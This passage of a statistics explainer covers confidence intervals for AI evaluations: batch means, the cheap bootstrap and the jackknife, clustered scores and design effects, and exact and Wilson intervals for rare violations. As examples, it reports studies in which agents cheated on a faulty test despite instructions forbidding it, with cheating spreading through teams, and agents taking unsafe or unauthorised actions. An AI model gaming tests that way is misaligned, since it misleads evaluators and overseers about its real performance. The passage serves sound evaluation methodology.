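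In the regression with 17 runs, the batch-means interval was 7% shorter than the cheap-bootstrap interval, but it missed the true coefficient 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the cheap bootstrap. The large-sample formula gives a half-length of about 0.099 here, so the cheap-bootstrap interval was the right length and the batch-means interval was too short. Each batch contained about 29,000 data points, but the predictors varied little and were strongly correlated, so each point carried little information about any one coefficient.

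He and Lam attribute the poor coverage to the nonlinearity of the regression. Another possible cause is software that shrinks coefficients towards zero, as some machine-learning packages do by default. This shrinkage would affect small batches most and make their results vary less. In either case, the remedy is to use fewer batches or a method whose runs use more of the data. With six runs, all five intervals had coverage within one percentage point of 90%.

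He and Lam's comparison on a simulated computer network was less precise, because they repeated it only 1,000 times. The data were 200 message lengths, and each run averaged 1,000 simulations of the network to reduce noise. The half-lengths of the batch-means and cheap-bootstrap intervals differed by less than 3% at every budget. Su and colleagues' interval was 9% to 11% longer than the batch-means interval.

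The theorem doesn't require independent data, as long as the results are jointly normal with a known pattern. He and Lam tested this on successive customers' times in a queue. They left out the cheap bootstrap because drawing customers one at a time destroys the dependence between neighbours. With six runs, the half-length was 0.120 for batch means and 0.123 for the new overlapping formula. With 17 runs, it was 0.115 for batch means and 0.110 for the overlapping formula, which also had slightly better coverage (90.3% compared with 89.3%). Su and colleagues' interval was the longest at both run counts.

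The theorem doesn't establish which method has the most accurate coverage when data are limited. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) addresses that problem by replacing the t critical value with one estimated by a further layer of resampling, which reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n². Each outer resample needs only a few inner resamples, such as five, but the outer layer has to be large. With 1,000 outer resamples the method takes about 6,000 runs, so it doesn't help an evaluator who can do only six.

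### When a run on less data costs less

Methods that use the same number of runs can need different amounts of compute. Suppose a run's compute is proportional to the amount of data it uses, as is often true of training. Batch means then needs as much compute as one run on the full data, however many batches there are, because it processes each data point once. The K-run jackknife processes each point K − 1 times, and the cheap bootstrap processes K full-sized data sets. With six runs, the jackknife needs as much compute as five full-data runs, the cheap bootstrap six, and He and Lam's overlapping scheme 2.5.

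Giving the methods the same computation instead of the same number of runs changes the comparison. The following table allows up to six full-data runs' worth of computation and assumes that every run has enough data for the large-sample theory to hold:

| Method | Runs | Computation, in full-data runs | Expected half-length, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap bootstrap | 6 | 6 | 2.45 |
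| Batched jackknife, K-run version | 7 | 6 | 2.35 |
| Full data and half-sized subsamples | 11 | 6 | 2.17 |
| Batch means | 30 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Full data and tenth-sized subsamples | 51 | 6 | 2.00 |

On these figures, smaller data sets and more runs would always be better if small data sets didn't give biased or erratic results, as they did in the regression with 17 batches. The best size therefore depends on how quickly the procedure deteriorates with less data, which an evaluator usually doesn't know before doing some runs.

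In the fine-tuning example, bias rules out batch means, and the choice among the other methods hardly matters. The next table shows what $6,000 buys at the earlier prices, assuming the full-data result has a standard error of four percentage points and the tests add no noise. The half-lengths include the extra spread that arises because models trained on fewer distinct examples perform worse.

| Method | Cost | Expected half-length |
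|---|---|---|
| Full data and five resamples | $6,000 | 10.2 points |
| Full data and seven subsamples of 300 | $5,900 | 10.2 points |
| Full data and five subsamples of 480 | $5,400 | 10.1 points |
| Batched jackknife, six runs | $5,400 | 9.8 points |

If the target is the success rate with 600 examples, the centre of the jackknife interval is 0.4 points too low, which is small compared with the interval's half-length.

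In measurements by Ohlendorff and colleagues on 10,000 simulated data points, an interval took a median of 1.14 seconds to compute from five half-sized subsamples and 1.96 seconds from five full-sized resamples. The ratio of 58% matches the ratio of data processed, which was equivalent to 3.5 full-data runs instead of six. Subsample size had almost no effect on interval length in large samples. With 8,000 data points and five subsamples, the intervals were 24% to 27% longer than those from a formula for the standard error, whether the subsamples contained half the data or 90% of it. With only 250 data points, the intervals were 31% longer than the formula's with half-sized subsamples and 27% longer with 90% subsamples.

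For large data sets, Ohlendorff and colleagues recommend at least 25 subsamples, each containing about 63% of the data. They call this subsample size a pragmatic choice and leave open how to select it from the data. The paper by He and Lam also leaves open which interval is best when cost depends on both the number of runs and the amount of data in each.

### When the runs are noisy

The theorem assumes that the noise within each run is negligible. If it isn't, the covariance pattern contains two unknown numbers, one for variation from the data and one for variation from the attempts. The theorem allows only one, so the tie no longer holds.

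The earlier example of a noisy evaluation shows how far apart the methods can be. The choice of training examples contributed 0.0016 to the variance of the measured success rate, and 50 attempts per model contributed another 0.0042. With six runs and 300 attempts in total, and ignoring bias for the moment, the expected half-lengths are:

| Method | Estimated variance of the centre | Expected half-length |
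|---|---|---|
| Batch means | 0.0023 | 12 points |
| Cheap bootstrap, version for noisy runs | 0.0058 | 20 points |
| Batched jackknife, K-run version | 0.0191 | 34 points |

Batch means does best because its centre is the average of all six results. This average uses all 300 attempts, so the noise adds only 0.0042/6 = 0.0007 to its variance. The cheap bootstrap's centre uses only the 50 attempts by the model trained on the full data. The jackknife's centre is as precise as that of batch means, but the method estimates the spread by multiplying the differences between runs by five, which also multiplies the noise in them. Its interval therefore almost always covers the target but is nearly three times as long as it needs to be.

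The batched jackknife is thus a poor choice for an evaluator who expects noisy runs. Batch means is attractive if the procedure works nearly as well on a sixth of the data as on all of it. The fine-tuning in this example doesn't, since a ten-point bias would be nearly as large as the 12-point half-length. The cheap bootstrap is therefore safer here, despite its longer interval.

In later work, RoyChowdhury and Lam deal with noise by requiring an ensemble size that restores the conditions of the theorem, but they don't identify the best interval for an evaluator who lacks the compute for it. *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (2024) cites sectioning and the cheap bootstrap as ways to get a valid interval when both kinds of noise are present. Its own method produces a band for the whole distribution of outputs instead of an interval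 for one number.

He and Lam describe finding the shortest interval for noisy runs as an open problem. A better interval than those in the table may well exist, because none of the three methods uses the individual attempts within each run. An evaluator can estimate the noise from those attempts without extra runs.

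## When scores are correlated

Runs can be correlated because they follow one another in time, because some share a source, such as a scenario, or because all share something, such as a grader. The three methods can handle the first two cases if the evaluator groups the data correctly, but none can handle the third case.

Serial dependence links observations that are close in time, like the successive waits in a queue that batch means was designed to handle. The theorem on the shortest interval allows this dependence if it fades with distance, which He and Lam state as a mixing condition. For any event in the early part of a sequence and any event that starts n steps later, the probability of both must approach the product of their separate probabilities, which it would equal if the events were independent. The difference must shrink at least as fast as 1/n⁵, so its upper limit must fall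 by a factor of 32 when n doubles. The process must also keep the same statistical behavior throughout, which it would not do if a developer updated the model halfway through the runs.

Clustered dependence arises when scores share a source, such as a scenario, a question template or a code repository. It doesn't weaken with time, so two runs of the same scenario are just as closely related if they take place a month apart. But scores from different clusters can still be independent, in which case an evaluator can measure the uncertainty by comparing clusters.

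The differences between scores don't reveal an error that all runs share. For example, if one grader marks every transcript and is too strict, every score is affected.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose each score is the sum of an overall average, a part that its whole cluster shares and a part of its own. If the shared part has variance σ_b² and the individual part σ_w², the intraclass correlation is

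ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 if clusters don't matter and 1 if all scores in a cluster are identical. With n scores in clusters of m, each score has a correlation of ρ with m − 1 others and of zero with the rest. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of a single score. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. An interval has to be longer by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% longer.

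In the invented data, the scores within a scenario have an average variance of 0.125. The variance of the twelve scenario rates is 0.120, but part of that is chance, because five runs don't give a scenario's exact rate. Chance accounts for 0.125/5 = 0.025, which leaves 0.095 for real differences between scenarios. The intraclass correlation ρ is therefore 0.095/(0.095 + 0.125) = 0.43, and the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.43 = 2.7. The 60 runs contain as much information about the general violation rate as one run of each of 22 different scenarios. With only twelve scenarios, the estimate of ρ is rough, and its approximate 95% interval is 0.2 to 0.7.

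Intraclass correlations around 0.43 are common in tests of agents. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-work agents in simulated workspaces, found 0.48 in a pilot. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. For most models, they ran each question 64 times. At a correlation of 0.30 to 0.77, 64 attempts at one question give only as much information as one to three attempts at different questions. Yet they recommend a confidence interval that uses the formula for independent scores, with the total number of attempts in the denominator. This interval would be 4.5 to 7 times too narrow for performance on similar questions.

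A low intraclass correlation can still matter if clusters are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found an intraclass correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction applies to comparisons between groups of prompts. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models answered the same prompts, which cancels out much of the difference between prompts.

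The design effect also depends on the statistic. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 1,000 clustered rows of data from documents. They were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating how much of the data lies below the median, but about 621 for the 95th percentile. The size of the effect depends on how often scores from one cluster fall on the same side of the threshold, so an evaluator can't apply a design effect calculated for an average to a quantile.

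### Three intervals from the same 60 runs

Grouping the runs differently gives a third interval for the invented data. Suppose the evaluator ran the twelve scenarios in five rounds, running each scenario once per round. Each round is a batch, and the five batches contain 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5 violations.

| Treatment of the 60 runs | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve batches, one per scenario | 0.100 | 11 | 0.30 ± 0.22 |
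| 60 independent scores | 0.060 | 59 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |
| Five batches, each with one run per scenario | 0.033 | 4 | 0.30 ± 0.09 |

The ±0.22 interval is for the agent's violation rate over all scenarios of this kind, so it allows for the chance that another twelve scenarios would have been easier or harder.

The interval of ±0.09 is for the violation rate on these twelve scenarios, which the evaluator would approach by running them thousands of times. Every batch contains the same scenarios, so the batch means differ only because the agent behaves inconsistently from run to run. This is the right interval if the developer wants to know whether a new version of the agent does better on a fixed test. An evaluator can also calculate it without batches, from the variance of 0.125 within scenarios, which gives a standard error of 0.046 with 48 degrees of freedom and again a half-length of 0.09.

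On average, the ±0.12 interval is too long for the rate on these twelve scenarios and too short for the rate on scenarios in general, which it would cover only about 77% of the time. In the release decision described earlier, the limit was 0.50. The ±0.12 interval runs from 0.18 to 0.42, so the developer could use it to justify releasing the agent. The correct interval for deployment runs from 0.08 to 0.52, so it doesn't establish that the rate is below the limit.

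### Errors that all batches share

The five batches in the last row of the table all use the same twelve scenarios. If those scenarios are unusually tempting, all five violation rates will overestimate the general rate. These estimates therefore have a correlation of 0.43, the same as the intraclass correlation.

The damage is easy to calculate. Suppose K batch estimates each have variance v and every pair has correlation r. Then

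variance of their average = v(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

expected value of S² = v(1 − r)

The correlation makes the average less precise and also makes the batches look more alike. Batch means uses S²/K as the variance of the average, so its t statistic is too large by a factor of

√((1 + (K − 1)r)/(1 − r))

For the five batches this is 2.2. The interval of ±0.09 comes from a procedure that would cover the general rate only about 73% of the time. Other correlations give the following coverage for a nominal 95% interval:

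| Correlation between batches | 2 batches | 6 batches | 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 62% | 35% |

Adding batches makes coverage worse. The interval keeps getting shorter, but the variance of the average can't fall below rv because averaging doesn't remove a shared error. Two batches give good coverage only because their critical value of 12.7 makes the interval extremely long.

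The evaluator can't estimate r from the batches, because normal estimates with variance v and correlation r scatter around their own average exactly as independent estimates with variance v(1 − r) do. If the correlation comes from shared scenarios, the evaluator can address it by regrouping the runs by scenario, but regrouping doesn't help if one grader marks every run. If an automated grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, an observed violation rate of 0.30 corresponds to a true rate of about 0.26, and 60,000 runs would reveal this error no better than 60 would.

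Every interval that the theorem compares is homogeneous, so if an error adds the same amount to every result, both ends of the interval move by that amount and its length stays the same. To detect such an error, the evaluator needs information from outside the sample, such as a human check of some transcripts or scores from several unrelated graders. Without that information, the evaluator should narrow the target to the rate for this model version, as measured by this grader.

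### Keeping clusters whole

Suppose an evaluator ignores the scenarios and divides the 60 runs at random into six batches of ten. Most scenarios will have runs in several batches, so the batches will be too similar, and batch means will estimate a standard error of about 0.06 instead of 0.10. The batched jackknife will give the same interval, as it always does for an average. A cheap bootstrap that draws individual runs will also underestimate the standard error, because its resamples contain runs from nearly all twelve scenarios. With six computations, each method's half-length averages about 0.15 and its coverage of the general rate is about 81%.

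The remedy is also the same for all three methods. Batch means must put all the runs of a scenario in one batch, the jackknife must leave out whole scenarios, and the cheap bootstrap must draw whole scenarios. In the fine-tuning example, suppose 30 people wrote the 600 training examples, each in a recognisable style. Each of the six batches should then contain all the examples by five people, and a resample should consist of 30 people drawn with replacement, with all their examples. This requires no more fine-tuning runs than before.

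*AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, is an example with many clusters. Its 1,249 test items are variants of 152 source trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps. For each of 20 models, the researchers resampled the trajectories 10,000 times, keeping all variants of a trajectory together. Every model took unsafe actions more often when the situation offered no safe way to proceed, and all 20 intervals for the difference excluded zero.

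The correction for correlation is sometimes small. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals, written by four language models and based on 200 groups of papers. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider and left the ranking unchanged.

Outsiders can make these corrections only if evaluators publish the grouping. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response but not the share of responses that are harmful, which Kaur considers more relevant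 to deployment. None of the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed gave enough information about dependence between responses to interpret the reported harm rates.

### When there are few clusters

Resampling whole clusters works poorly if there are only a few of them. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages between agents affect safety, had only 12 pairs of tasks for one comparison. It advises caution with so few pairs, even for intervals that allow for clustering. It also repeats the analysis without each pair in turn, but notes that such checks don't create independent evidence.

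Qiu measured how badly the method can fail in the GSM-Symbolic experiment partly described in the first section. A small mathematics model attempted each of 5,000 problems 64 times. Each draw sampled 100 problems with 16 attempts each to estimate the score on the full pool. Templates account for about three quarters of the variance between problems, so ten variants of one template give little more information than one.

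| Problems drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

Coverage in the first row exceeds 95% because drawing 100 templates uses up a large part of the pool, so the score varies less than the ordinary formula assumes.

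The 85% coverage in the last row probably comes more from the percentile bootstrap than from clustering. Four of the ten templates are at one difficulty level, and three are at each of the other two. Resampling so few templates within each level underestimates the variance by about 30%, and the percentile interval doesn't use a t critical value to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. For normal data, these two faults together would reduce coverage to about 85%. A t interval based on the variation between templates would correct both.

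With even fewer clusters, a t interval is valid but too long to be useful. Qiu also drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix 500 real software faults from 12 code repositories. Resampling repositories gave 91% coverage with eight, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With two repositories, the percentile interval runs roughly from one repository's success rate to the other's, and the target lies between them about half the time. A t interval's half-length would be 6.4 times the difference between the two rates, or ±64 points for a ten-point difference. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no length.

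Qiu estimates the intraclass correlation ρ from other data and multiplies the length of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per cluster. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 other questions gave a typical ρ of 0.74. For ten templates with ten variants each, the multiplier is 2.77, which raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on the designs with fewer than 100 templates. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten earlier agents gave a ρ of 0.037, and the corrected intervals had 94% to 95% coverage, even with a single repository. The correction can do better than a t interval from two clusters because it uses outside knowledge, and the theorem on the shortest interval covers only methods that don't.

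The correction has several limits:

- It failed for pass@16, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilots gave values of ρ anywhere from 0 to 0.61 for this measure. This is a serious limit for safety work, where an attacker may need to succeed only once in many attempts.
- The value of ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark. It ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 among the SWE-bench agents, and Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic.
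- The pilot must not share sources with the evaluation. Qiu first separated the data by template, but templates at different difficulty levels came from the same original questions. Separating by original question left the results for single attempts unchanged but lowered coverage for pass@16.
- The pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation. It pays for itself only if the evaluator reuses ρ many times or already has results from earlier models.

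A successful correction also doesn't prove that shared sources are the cause. MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped its problems by subject and difficulty. When each draw took all the problems from a random selection of these groups, the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But the scores varied because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage.

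### Clusters with unequal variances

One repository may contribute 200 tasks and another five, so their success rates can differ greatly in precision. The t interval is derived assuming equal variances, but it is also valid when they differ. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, propose dividing the data into a few groups, computing an estimate from each and applying the ordinary t interval to those estimates. This is batch means, except that the analyst chooses groups that are independent of each other.

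Their method relies on a 2005 theorem by Bakirov and Székely. If the group estimates are independent, normal and centred on the same target, a 95% t interval covers the target at least 95% of the time, whatever their variances. The result holds for any number of groups when nominal coverage is about 91.7% or more, but at 90% it holds only for up to 14 groups.

With unequal variances, coverage is usually above 95%, so the interval is longer than necessary. Weighting every cluster equally can also lose precision. Suppose five clusters give estimates with a standard deviation of 1 and a sixth gives one with a standard deviation of 5. The plain average has a standard error of 0.91, compared with 0.45 if the evaluator knew the variances and weighted the clusters accordingly. The theorem of He and Lam doesn't apply to the plain average here because it requires known ratios between the variances.

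Ibragimov and Müller do prove a more limited kind of optimality. When the variances are equal, the t test is at least as likely to detect a false hypothesis as any other test that remains valid whatever the variances are and whose result doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. In this case, not knowing the variance lowers the t test's chance of detecting a false hypothesis by at most 32 percentage points with four groups, 13 with eight and 5.8 with 16.

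The analyst still has to decide what counts as a group. In GSM-Symbolic, it could be a template or the original question behind several templates. Larger groups are more likely to be independent, but there are fewer of them, so the interval is wider. Ibragimov and Müller prove that the analyst can't settle this choice from the data. Any method that uses the data to switch to smaller groups, and gains precision by doing so, will give invalid results for some data that satisfy the original assumption. Their later paper, *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, provides a test of whether a finer grouping is adequate. The test can indicate that templates are too fine a grouping, but passing it doesn't prove that templates are independent.

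The right grouping also depends on what is being estimated. Ibragimov and Müller consider a large random sample of US households from 12 regions. The households are independent for a statement about the present US population, but for a general statement about how people decide how much to work, the independent units are the 12 regions, because the regions would have been different under other circumstances. Likewise, the violation rate on twelve fixed scenarios is a different quantity from the rate on scenarios in general.

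When there are few groups, a little leftover correlation between them does limited harm. Ibragimov and Müller calculated that, with four groups of equal variance and a correlation that fades with distance, a 5% test rejects a true hypothesis more than 7.5% of the time only if the correlation between neighbouring groups exceeds 0.18. The theorem doesn't apply to skewed estimates, which the next section covers.

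### Agents that influence one another

The runs discussed so far are correlated because they share a source. Runs can also be correlated because agents that work together change one another's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

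Many of Vaid's experiments show each agent a prepared record. The agents can't influence one another, so two agents that work on different problems give separate evidence. In live teams, one agent's early cheating can change everything that follows, so the independent unit is the whole team.

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, Vaid planted one cheating agent and 64 honest ones, leaving 191 free to choose whether to cheat. Agents saw the previous work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The 12 networks contained 2,292 free agents, but even a small intraclass correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 190 × 0.05 = 10.5, so the 2,292 agents would provide about as much information as 218 independent ones.

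Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference. These figures appear to come from 764 agents in four networks, two of each type. If the agents were independent, the eight-point gap would be 2.4 standard errors, enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero. But comparing two networks with two others leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 4.303. The interval would then exclude zero only if the standard deviation among networks of the same type were below 1.9 points. Even if agents didn't influence one another, chance would make that standard deviation about 3.3 points.

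Dividing a network into smaller groups wouldn't reliably produce more independent units. In a random network where each agent has six neighbours, an agent can have as many as 186 others within three links, which leaves few agents far apart.

The same reasoning applies when a person tries to break a model's safeguards and adapts each attempt to the model's last response. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

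Even whole networks are independent only if the quantity being estimated is conditional on what they share, such as the programming problem. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. On the second, Vaid found no cheating in 3,055 agents, counting each agent once per round. Running more networks on the first problem would give a more precise cheating rate for that problem, but estimating the rate for programming problems in general would require many more than two problems.

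## When scores are binary, rare or skewed

Suppose an agent completes 100 independent runs without a violation. Every batch then has a violation rate of zero, and so does every resample and every set of runs that leaves out one batch. Batch means, the batched jackknife and the cheap bootstrap therefore give an interval of 0 ± 0, as do the ordinary t interval and a percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. Taken literally, this interval means the true violation rate is exactly zero, which 100 runs can't establish.

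When violations are rare, an evaluation often records none. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a method then gives an interval of zero length at zero, it misses the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 63%, whatever the nominal level. The ordinary t interval has about 63% coverage here, because it contains 1% whenever the runs produce between one and five violations.

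The risk depends on the expected number of violations, which is the number of runs times the true violation rate. With 10,000 runs and a true rate of 0.01%, the chance of seeing none is again 37%. At a true rate of 1%, that chance falls to 5% after about 300 runs.

Every homogeneous interval must collapse to the single point zero when all the results are zero. Doubling these results leaves them unchanged, so the interval's endpoints must stay the same. But homogeneity also requires the endpoints to double, so both must be zero. The theorem on the shortest interval is still correct because it assumes a fixed violation rate as the amount of data grows, which makes the chance of seeing no violations approach zero.

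### Intervals that use the binomial distribution

The number of violations in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so an evaluator can calculate how probable any count would be at any true rate. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, keeps every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For k violations, its ends are

- the lower rate at which the chance of k or more violations is 2.5%; and
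- the upper rate at which the chance of k or fewer violations is 2.5%.

With no violations, the lower end is 0, and the upper end θ solves (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025. This gives θ = 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6%.

The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time at every rate and sample size. Coverage is usually higher because counts are whole numbers, so the chance of missing the true rate on each side can't be exactly 2.5% at every rate. With 100 runs and a true rate of 1%, the interval contains the true rate when there are three or fewer violations, which happens 98% of the time.

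An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side. With no violations, the limit is then close to 3/n:

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper end of the exact 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 26% |
| 30 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.30% |

A reported rate of 0%, such as GPT-6 Astra's in OpenAI's test of unauthorised actions, is therefore much weaker evidence of a low true rate when it comes from few attempts than when it comes from many.

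The exact interval also avoids impossible rates. For Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones, the t interval runs from −0.05 to 0.65, and the exact interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65.

A common alternative is the Wilson interval, from 1927. It keeps every rate θ that satisfies

|observed rate − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The textbook interval is calculated with the observed rate under the square root, so its length is zero when the observed rate is zero. Wilson's interval uses the true rate being tested under the square root instead. With no violations in n runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84). *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how language models' protective interventions vary with deployment, uses Wilson intervals because many of its results were 0 or 30 out of 30 runs. For 0 out of 30, the upper end is 11.4%. All the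 runs used a single vignette, so the study warns against using the intervals to generalise to other scenarios.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before the runs, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the rate after k violations in n runs follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For 0 violations in 100 runs, the middle 95% of this distribution extends from 0.025% to 3.6%. The lower end is above zero even though no violation occurred, so a one-sided limit makes more sense here.

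All three intervals assume that scores are 0 or 1, so they are not homogeneous, and He and Lam's theorem doesn't cover comparisons between them and batch means, the batched jackknife or the cheap bootstrap. This assumption can also make an interval shorter. For 10 successes in 20 runs, the t interval is 0.50 ± 0.24, the exact interval is 0.50 ± 0.23 and the Wilson interval is 0.50 ± 0.20. The t interval is wider because it allows for an unknown spread, although the spread of binary scores can be calculated from their average.

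An evaluator should therefore use one of these intervals for independent violations counted in case A, where each run adds a score. They help less in case B. Suppose a developer fine-tunes six models on separate batches of data and each completes 100 attempts without a violation. Attempts by the same model share its training data, so the independent units are the six models, and the upper limit of 0.6% for 600 independent attempts does not apply. The exact interval for 0 out of 6 reaches 46%, so up to 46% of models trained this way might produce at least one violation in 100 attempts.

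### Ties

Small binary samples can also cause zero-length intervals when violations are common. Suppose an evaluator observes 10 successes in 20 runs and draws one resample for the cheap bootstrap. The chance that the resample also contains exactly 10 successes is

C(20, 10)/2²⁰ = 184,756/1,048,576 = 17.6%

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 runs out of 20. The interval then has zero length. If the resample differs by even one success, the half-length is at least 12.706 × 1/20, or 0.64, and the interval contains every possible rate. With a true rate near one half, a nominal 95% interval therefore has about 82% coverage, and it is uninformative whenever it is right.

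Batch means has the same problem with two runs. If the evaluator randomly splits these 20 scores into two batches of ten, both batches contain five successes 34% of the time, and the interval then has zero width. The batched jackknife gives the same interval for an average.

A few more resamples solve the problem in this example, because the chance that five resamples all match the original is about 1 in 5,900. The problem is harder to solve when the procedure tends to return the same answer. For instance, a prompt search on resampled tasks may choose the same prompt as the original search, and the evaluator may score that prompt using stored answers. If each search has a 60% chance of doing this, all five give the original result in 8% of studies. The interval then has zero length, which wrongly suggests that the choice of tasks has no effect on the result.

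### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals in the simulations that gave 92.5% coverage for the textbook interval. These simulations used 3 to 100 questions. The bootstrap also fell well short of nominal coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to nominal coverage even with few questions, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. On real results from a 20-question test of tool use, some textbook intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

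The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because its uniform prior matched the distribution from which the simulation drew the true rates. With such a match, a Bayesian interval always has nominal coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were often too long in small samples, though this faded with more data.

An interval with good average coverage can still have poor coverage at low rates. With ten runs and a true rate of 2%, the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contains the true rate only if there are no violations, which happens 82% of the time.

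Arawjo tested more extreme rates, using twelve values from 2% to 98%. Averaged over these rates and several sample sizes up to 100, the results for nominal 95% intervals were:

| Interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average end-to-end length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 |
| Ordinary t | 83.7% | 16.6% | 0.205 |
| Bayesian, independent scores | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.209 |
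| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Exact binomial | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

The Wilson interval was only 2% longer than the t interval on average, yet its coverage was almost 12 percentage points higher. The t interval is too short when violations are few and longer than necessary when the rate is near one half. The exact interval, which guarantees coverage, was another 10% longer. The t interval did better on samples from real benchmarks, where the rates were less extreme, with 91.5% coverage.

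Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that evaluators should avoid the textbook and bootstrap intervals in small samples, but disagrees about how to compare two models on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. The formula's coverage never fell below 90%, whereas the Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 questions. One likely cause is the method's numerical approximation, which draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. Fewer of those guesses fit as the number of questions grows.

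*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) treats the normal approximation behind the textbook interval as adequate above about 100 questions. Wang doesn't discuss Bowyer and colleagues' work, and the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and one of his main examples is a model with 50% accuracy on 164 questions. With 100 questions and a true rate of 50%, the textbook interval has 94% coverage. The chance of seeing no violations limits coverage to at most 87% when the true rate is 2%, and to at most 63% when it is 1%. A threshold of 100 questions is therefore reasonable for many capability tests but unsafe for rare misbehaviour. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the approximation is always reliable.

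### Rare scores in clusters

The exact and Wilson intervals assume independent runs, so they are too narrow when runs share a scenario or another source of variation. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for models' behaviour in games, where many rates were close to 0 or 1. It also computes intervals by resampling whole groups of trials that share a game and a prompt. These were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate. The study's figures show the wider of the two intervals.

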